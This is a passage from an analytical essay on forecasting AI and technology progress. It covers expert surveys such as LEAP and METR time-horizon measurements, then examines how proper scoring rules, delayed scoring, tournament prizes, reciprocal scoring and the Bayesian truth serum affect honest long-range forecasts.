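### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Its second round, in mid-2025, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's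 *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports medians of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

AI solved two of the problems in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company said it had started work on 1 September. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

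The forecasting question is still open, however. It will resolve "yes" only after the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial AI assistance. For an assisted solution, most of a five-specialist panel must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and could probably not have been made without AI. The dispute over whether OpenAI drew on outside mathematicians' unpublished research could therefore matter if the panel has to judge the Navier–Stokes proof.

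The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, followed by general acceptance among mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) welcomed the Riemann proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defended the "unhurried" pace of evaluation and announced no prize.

A proof published in late 2026 cannot satisfy the two-year rule before late 2028. If the organisers wait for a full evaluation, the 2027 version of the question will resolve "no", even though AI solved the problems in 2026. The 2030 version could also resolve "no", because the only prize awarded so far came seven years after publication. The criteria do not mention awarding a prize, so the organisers might accept an earlier statement from the institute.

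The 20% forecasts may therefore reflect doubts about the procedure as well as about AI. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, since Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. Hassabis's date was only a few months too early for the field as a whole, though a rival company published first.

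This surprise followed the benchmark results and the 2022 milestones, where experts had also expected too little progress. On its own, it would not discredit a 20% forecast, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

### The length of software tasks

A later LEAP question asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. An AI with a three-hour horizon usually finishes a three-hour task several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not the time the AI spends working.

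Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

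The experts seem to have assumed an outdated rate of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was roughly the average rate from 2019 to 2025. More recently the doubling time had been about four months, which would turn 1.5 hours in April into about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

Some of the best-placed forecasters also guessed low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and came third in the AI Digest contest, revisited an earlier forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The forecast, made in January, was for the 50% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The best model's horizon at that point was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra forecast 24 to allow for faster recent progress. By early March a new model had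 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low.

But these measurements are rough. The plausible range for that 12-hour figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. An 18-minute gap between a forecast and a measurement is therefore too small to mean much.

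The same multiple in task length can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

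METR also does not test every model, so the official result could miss one with a longer horizon than any on record. Even so, the median forecasts will almost certainly prove too low. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially.

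### From short-run accuracy to distant dates

Almost all of these forecasts were made less than ten years ahead, and many only one year ahead. The nuclear proliferation experts discussed earlier made good forecasts over a 25-year span, but they were predicting the decisions of governments.

The outcomes of these questions are also related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. The same advances in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would have underestimated all three scores. Both climate questions depended on companies building expensive equipment. The contrast between the fields therefore rests on little more than one surprise in each.

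Benchmarks also cover only part of what people mean by human-level AI. They favour tasks that a computer can mark, and AI companies can train their systems on such tasks. For its November update, METR also tested judgement by asking AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

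People can therefore agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much closer high benchmark scores bring AGI.

Individual skill made little difference in the 2022 tournament. Neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

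Short-run accuracy was also no guide to whose view of the distant future to trust, since the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Results were similar among the AI Digest forecasters. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others but scored about the same (an average of −0.014 against +0.059, where higher is better).

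### Moving every expert date later

These results don't support adding a fixed number of years to every expert forecast. Adding five years would have improved many of the cultured-meat companies' predictions, but it would have moved the 2022 panel's date for proving difficult theorems from 2037 to 2042, further from the correct answer of 2026.

Adding a fixed number of years also changes near forecasts proportionally more than distant ones. Five extra years make a two-year forecast three and a half times as long, but lengthen a 40-year forecast by only an eighth. A multiplier like Todd's avoids this problem, but it still has to be based on a suitable reference class. The record since 2022 supports moving most experts' dates earlier for AI test scores, while the few results available support moving them later for equipment that companies have to build and sell at a competitive price.

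High-level machine intelligence covers physical work as well as mathematics and programming, so it would require progress in both. No forecast of it has yet come true, so nobody can calculate a correction from experience. Widening the range of dates in both directions is easier to justify than moving the median.

More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

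## Scoring rules and what they can do over decades

Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to keep forecasters honest with scoring rules, formulas that calculate a score from a stated probability and the eventual outcome. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace these rules back to meteorologists of the 1950s. A weather forecaster gets a score the next day, but someone who forecasts a technology for 2050 has to wait decades and may have other reasons to give a particular answer in the meantime.

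### Two scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap that earlier sections used to compare forecasts (lower is better). If *r* is the reported probability, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

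The last term does not depend on the report, and (*r* − *p*)² is smallest, at zero, when *r* equals *p*, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected score. However, a report ten percentage points away from the forecaster's belief adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so the rule barely penalizes small distortions.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln *r* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. Lower is again better. The derivative of the expected score with respect to *r* is (*r* − *p*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)), which is negative when *r* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the expected score is again lowest at *r* = *p*.

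The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for unlikely events. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 2% and says 4% expects to lose as much as one who believes 50% and says 52%. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's expected loss is about eight times the second's. This matters for technology forecasts because a 2% chance of arrival each year puts the median 34 years away, while a 4% chance puts it 17 years away. The logarithmic score's drawback is its unlimited penalty. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Metaculus, which bases its scores on logarithms, rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range its questions allow.

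### When someone else also rewards the forecast

The proof assumes that forecasters care only about the score. Suppose that a forecaster also gains *b* times *r* from outside, perhaps because investors like to hear that a technology will probably arrive by a certain date. Let *k* be the stake, the amount she loses for each point of Brier score, and *w* the accountability weight. Her expected payoff today is

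*b* × *r* − *k* × *w* × [(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]

This is highest when one more unit of *r* brings in as much from outside as it loses on the score, so that *b* = 2*kw*(*r* − *p*). Her best report is therefore

*r* = *p* + *b* / (2*kw*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If the outside reward favours a low probability instead, *b* is negative and the lowest possible report is 0. The table takes a forecaster who believes the probability is 20%, with *k* = 1, *b* = 0.1 or −0.1, and the same assumptions about *w* as before.

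| Time until scoring | *w* | Best report if others reward a high number | Best report if others reward a low number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 5 years | 0.46 | 31% | 9% |
| 10 years | 0.21 | 43% | 0% |
| 25 years | 0.02 | 100% | 0% |

The Brier score is proper in every row, but it fails in the lower rows because its reward becomes too small relative to the outside one. To hold the exaggeration at five percentage points over 25 years, the organiser would have to multiply the stake by about 47. The more durable institution imagined earlier, with a weight of 0.23 after 25 years, would reduce the inflated report from 100% to 42%, which is still more than double what the forecaster believes. The formula also ignores people's scruples, and few outside rewards rise with the stated probability as smoothly as it assumes.

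A late score also gives forecasters little reason to do research. Suppose a week's work would tell the same forecaster whether the true chance is 40% or zero, which she considers equally likely. The work would cut her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. With a stake of $1,000, that improvement is worth $40 if the score comes at once and about 85 cents if it comes in 25 years.

### Questions that can only settle early with a yes

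Delay can distort a forecast even when nobody offers an outside reward. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against certain technology companies by January 2025. A "yes" would soon earn him a lot of points, but a "no" could come only years later, when, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

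Most questions about technology, such as "Will it arrive within 25 years?", can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives the technology a 20% chance and expects that, if it arrives, it will do so in about ten years. The penalty for a low number then has a weight of 0.21 and the penalty for a high number has a weight of 0.02, so she does best by reporting about 72%. An organiser can remove this bias by withholding every score until the deadline, but then all the scores have the lower weight of 0.02.

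Some platforms' scoring formulas made the problem worse. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, multiplied each forecaster's average Brier score by the share of time the question was open that they had a prediction in place. When a question closed early, the site counted only the time up to the closing date. A year-long question that resolved after two weeks therefore counted as much as one that ran the whole year.

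Sempere and Lawsen proved that this rule is not proper. In their example an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports *r* for those weeks and zero afterwards expects

0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²

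which is lowest when *r* is about 74%. The distortion grows as the early period becomes a smaller part of the whole. If the event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and none after that, the best opening report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, having apparently entered 1% as 1.)

They found one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early probabilities looked too high. They doubted that anyone had exaggerated on purpose, since people can pick up a habit from their scores without knowing why it works. Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told them it already knew of the flaw. It said it had raised the problem during the government-funded tournament that used the rule, but other participants had voted against a change. A simple fix is to give a question that closes a tenth of the way through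 its planned life a tenth of the weight.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many tournaments use a proper scoring rule to rank people and then reward only those at the top. Like competition for publicity among economists, this encourages forecasters to stand apart from their rivals. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else, and finds that they should typically push their reported probabilities towards zero or one.

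In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, so her chance of the prize rises to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

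Distorting forecasts helps a player most when a tournament has few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true odds and faced 30 others. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer no longer helped much.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always strictly reward honesty if the answers and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their remedy is a lottery. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize, and the organiser then adjusts it:

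chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here the score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example, the forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Honesty now improves her chance slightly, but the better forecaster often loses. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster's chance could not exceed 2%.

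A second version holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. This version suits long-range technology questions poorly because there are few of them and the same breakthrough can settle several.

Ranking also affects which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen showed that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because she should expect answering to worsen her average. Uncertain questions about technology would then attract mostly forecasters with worse records or extreme opinions. Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told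 Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money.

### Explaining the rule can make answers worse

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with a task whose correct answers they knew. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for instance eight in ten, and then asked them for that chance. A student who reported *q* had a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. This converts the Brier score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so honest reporting is the best strategy even for people who dislike risk.

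All the students heard that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning. Those who also saw exactly how each possible answer would change their chances gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who did not see the numbers. A third group saw the numbers and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, and they were wrong 32.5% of the time. In another group, who learned the payoffs gradually from feedback, the error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

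Students who saw the numbers tended to move their answers towards 50%. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes those chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Many students apparently gave up one percentage point overall to make their chance of winning depend less on the urn. One wrote afterwards that answering 50–50 guaranteed a 75% chance of the money whichever urn it was.

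*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed that reports were pulled towards the centre. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which elaborate payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking. However, Danz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and both did better than no payment. Their own result mainly supports telling people that honest reporting is in their financial interest, without showing them a table of payoffs.

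In a technology survey, a pull towards 50% would raise the stated chance of arrival by an early date and lower the stated chance of arrival by a late one. The median arrival date would stay the same, but the forecaster would appear less certain than they were.

### Scoring sooner, and hiding names

An organiser can shorten the wait by scoring a timeline one year at a time. For each coming year, forecasters state the chance that the technology will arrive that year if it has not arrived before. The organiser scores each forecast at the end of its year, whether or not the technology arrived that year, which removes the bias towards early dates. The first score has a weight of 0.86.

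We learn little from a year in which nothing happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a technology a 2% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 4%. Ten years without the technology are 82% likely if the first is right and 66% likely if the second is. Someone who believes 2% but reports 4% expects to lose only 0.0004 of a Brier point each year, or 40 cents on a $1,000 stake. Probabilities for the 2040s also can't be scored until the 2040s, so a forecaster could be honest about the next few years and exaggerate the rest.

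Under an ordinary average Brier score, people gain by waiting to forecast until the answer is nearly obvious, and scores that take account of timing can help with this. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose proper scores that give more weight to errors made late in a question's life, when good information is easier to find. They tested these scores on 9,694 forecasters who had answered 498 questions in a four-year tournament, and their preferred version separated superforecasters from the rest better than the alternatives. But if the weights grow in proportion to the time elapsed, the first five years of a 25-year question count for only 4% of the total, and the last five for 36%. Such weighting may be a good way to find skilled people, but it gives them even less reason to take care over an early forecast.

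Anonymity reduces the outside reward, as it probably did in the nuclear proliferation study. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners' names secret for this reason, though they add that organisers might then have to offer more money. In the formula, anonymity lowers *b*, but it also lowers *k* for anyone who mainly wanted a reputation for accuracy. It helps most where fame or funding is the main temptation, and elsewhere may only make people careless.

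### Public records and who grades them

Publishing a record of predictions makes later checking more likely and gives the forecaster a reputation to protect. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. He began reviewing them publicly every New Year's Day with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Few people commit to 32 years of public review, and those who do may be unusually confident or careful.

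A record is also only as reliable as its grading. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), the inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from a book he wrote in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. Stuart Armstrong later divided the same book's predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results from nine volunteers he recruited himself and from a second group recruited through a website.

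| Grader | True or nearly true | False or nearly false | Partial or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Second group | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Kurzweil's defences of particular predictions explain part of the gap. He predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and counted this as correct because music players, cameras and phones contain computers. He also counted some predictions as essentially correct if they seemed likely to come true within a few years, because he had made them for decades rather than single years.

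He also had a commercial interest in a good record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses, including a training institute that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision. But an author with nothing to sell might grade himself just as generously, because he remembers what he meant and reads his vague sentences that way. The volunteers may have graded too harshly. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that some graders did not know which products were already on sale, and that one failed idea, when split into several statements, was counted as several failures.

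Even the two independent groups differed by 12 percentage points, so outside grading does not make a vague prediction precise. But it removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and it allowed a comparison over time. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later panel rated 24% of his predictions for 2019 as true or weakly true and 52% as plainly false. A forecaster can avoid most of these arguments by writing down in advance what will count as success and naming someone else to judge it.

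### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system has no career to protect and will not retire before its forecasts come due. By 2026 the best systems were also about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, which uses questions from prediction sites and questions about economic and other data series. Five months earlier, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

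In a Metaculus contest held from January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

The people who reported and disputed these results had a stake in them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing current AI with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is reasonable, and the institute had raised it itself, but Good Judgment sells human forecasts. Start-ups that sell AI forecasts likewise have an incentive to advertise their best results.

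The incentives of bot makers can also change the forecasts. Metaculus's contest had a $50,000 prize pool, and its scoring software treated some whole-number quantities, such as aircraft deliveries, as if they could take any value. Some makers had their bots put probability only on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more informative. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" and changed the affected questions when it found them.

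AI systems can also inherit distortions from the human forecasts they use. On half of its questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from a prediction site, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. The price reflects how likely people on the site thought the event was. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, and the top AI system came closest to beating them. For a technology expected in 2050, there may be no good price to start from, only published forecasts by people with the incentives described in earlier sections.

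Most of the evidence also concerns questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander, describes asking two commercial AI systems whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems' forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The first system's forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

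Testing an AI system on the past, for example by having it forecast 2025 using only what people knew in 2000, would avoid the wait, but the system may have learned the answers in training or may find them while searching for information. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* questions several claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Using a system trained only on old documents would make the test fairer, if its makers could keep out every later document.

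People can also discount a machine's forecast when they dislike it. Alexander asked the same two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on activity in data centres, and they gave it 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He had some reason to think so, because AI experts had predicted AI progress better than superforecasters had. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems the first time their forecasts conflicted with his views, and they had no long-range record he could use to check his excuse.

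## Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

An organiser who cannot wait until 2050 can score forecasters' answers against other people's and pay them this month. Researchers call this intersubjective scoring. It removes most of the delay that weakens late scores as incentives. On the assumptions used earlier, a prize due next month keeps about 99% of its value to a forecaster today. The drawback is that this method rewards forecasters for agreeing with other people, who may be wrong.

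### Paying two groups to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple version. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Since the payment does not depend on the event, the method also works for questions whose answers can never be observed, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends it for long-range questions about threats to humanity's survival.

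People who can't communicate can still coordinate their answers by aiming for the truth. Both groups can look up the same evidence, and each knows that the other's members are usually accurate. Unless a forecaster has a particular reason to expect the other group to be wrong, her best prediction of its answer is her own best guess about the world.

Forecasters can also coordinate on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone expects zero, nobody gains by working harder, because a lone answer of 500 million wins nothing. The same holds if everyone expects 100 million. But if Anna always does the work, the other two know that someone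 in the group does, and all three expect serious work to lead to the same figure, then 500 million is the only answer they can all settle on.

An organiser can try to recruit someone like Anna but can't be sure of having succeeded. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest that judges reward well-argued explanations, which makes laziness easier to spot. They also suggest keeping team membership secret and using more than two teams, so that friends on different teams cannot easily coordinate their answers.

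### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, Covid cases in India and the temperature in Sydney, giving a best guess and a range for each. Everyone received $5, and each group had five bonuses of $100. One group competed for the bonuses on accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score. Another competed on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery for the bonuses, so accuracy made no difference.

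The table shows the median participant's error in standard deviations from the control group's average error, so lower is better. The control group's medians are below zero because some very bad forecasts raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of whole ranges | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
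| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Participants paid for matching did clearly better than the control group. Their best guesses were about as good as those of participants paid for accuracy. Their ranges were somewhat worse, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

This is encouraging, but it tested something easier than reciprocal scoring. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that ordinary participants predicted the forecasts of a panel they had reason to think much better than themselves, while the panel did not have to predict theirs. Participants were also told in the instructions that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win, so some of the benefit may have come from that advice. And the outcomes were less than four weeks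 away, which left much less room for a shared mistake than a forecast for 2050 would.

The second study used the full method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year and the next, and how 11 policies and two packages of policies would change the totals. Over two weeks, members worked alone for the first four days and then discussed the questions within their team.

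The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected the most from a package that combined compulsory masks, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

Only the forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly, and both were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Pandemics are hard to predict, and forecasters paid for accuracy might have done no better, though the study had no such group for comparison. But the teams' agreement with each other did not guarantee that they were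 right.

### When everyone shares a bias

If both groups make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. Two groups of AI researchers who all had the same excitement, or the same caution, would predict each other's forecasts very well. An organiser might then take their agreement as evidence that the forecasts were right.

The method does more damage when one forecaster can see the mistake. Suppose she expects a milestone in 2045 but thinks the other group will say 2035. If *a* is how much she cares about being right and *g* is the weight of the prize, her best answer is

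(*a* × 2045 + *g* × 2035) / (*a* + *g*)

If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she should say 2037. Doubling the prize moves her answer to about 2036, whereas a bigger prize under a proper scoring rule would move it closer to 2045. Karger and colleagues use a model of this form but assume every forecaster's information is unbiased, so the truth and the other group's expected answer are the same.

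They reply that the groups should consist of people with strong records, because nobody would expect such people to be biased and so nobody would gain by imitating a bias. This is a reasonable defence for subjects on which the record was earned, but superforecasters' records come mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than experts did, but were more accurate than experts on hydrogen prices. Paying experts to match them would have made the AI forecasts worse and the hydrogen forecasts better, so an organiser would have to know in advance which group to trust on each subject.

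The forecasters in the Covid study also behaved less simply than the defence assumes. Of the nineteen who answered an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15%. The reasons forecasters gave included that they suspected the other team of bias (four forecasters) and that they treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong (seven).

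Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article gains nothing from it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will probably find most of the relevant information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But one reader cannot move the median of 50 forecasts without persuading many of the others. An employee of an AI company who has seen confidential results has even less reason to use them, because the other group may have no way to learn of them.

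Agreement with a crowd may be more useful for identifying good forecasters than for paying them. Lehmann describes work by Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, who scored forecasters on past outcomes where these were known and otherwise on closeness to the crowd. The combined score predicted later accuracy better than past results alone, especially when a forecaster had a short record. However, closeness to the crowd predicted accuracy strongly in one of their two datasets and very weakly in the other.

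### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring method meant to remove the incentive to agree with the majority. People give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. An answer scores high if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 researchers whether human-level AI will arrive by 2050. Forty say yes, and they predict on average that 34% of the group will agree with them. The 60 who say no predict that only 22% will say yes. The method combines the predictions with a geometric average, which gives 26.2% for yes and 73.0% for no. The scores are then

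yes: ln(0.40 / 0.262) ≈ 0.42

no: ln(0.60 / 0.730) ≈ −0.20

Each person also earns points for predicting the shares well.

Someone who expects AI by 2050 can know that she is in the minority and still score best by reporting her real view. She treats her own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think, so she expects more people to say yes than those who disagree with her do. She therefore expects her answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicted. This makes the method better suited than reciprocal scoring to a field in which people hide unfashionable opinions. It doesn't correct a mistaken opinion that people sincerely share, because it rewards them for reporting what they think.

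The proof holds only for a large group whose members would all agree if they had the same information, but Lehmann notes that real respondents often start from very different assumptions. Respondents must also choose among fixed answers, so the organiser has to divide a timeline into ranges of years. In a study of long-term energy prices that Lehmann reviews, experts who predicted either a moderate or a very large rise in oil prices scored well, while those who predicted something in between got a negative score. No sensible measure of accuracy would produce that pattern, which suggests that the theory's assumptions did not hold.

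Most experiments have not really tested the formula, because researchers usually tell participants that honest answers will earn the most and leave out the mathematics, an approach Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It works fairly well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings. People asked only what they would donate said 77%, but those who were also told that truthful answers paid best said 47%. In other experiments, the researchers paid participants for every name they claimed to recognise, including invented ones. Telling them that honest answers would earn the most removed nearly all of the resulting exaggeration.

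That is some of the most direct evidence that an assurance can offset a reward for distortion, and it fits the finding by Danz and colleagues that people answer better without a table of payoffs. But the stakes were small, and the questions were about the participants themselves. The assurance that honesty pays best may also be untrue, since it holds only if others are honest too. Professional forecasters with a funding round at stake would have good reason to check whether it is true.

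### Peer prediction and the temptation to coordinate

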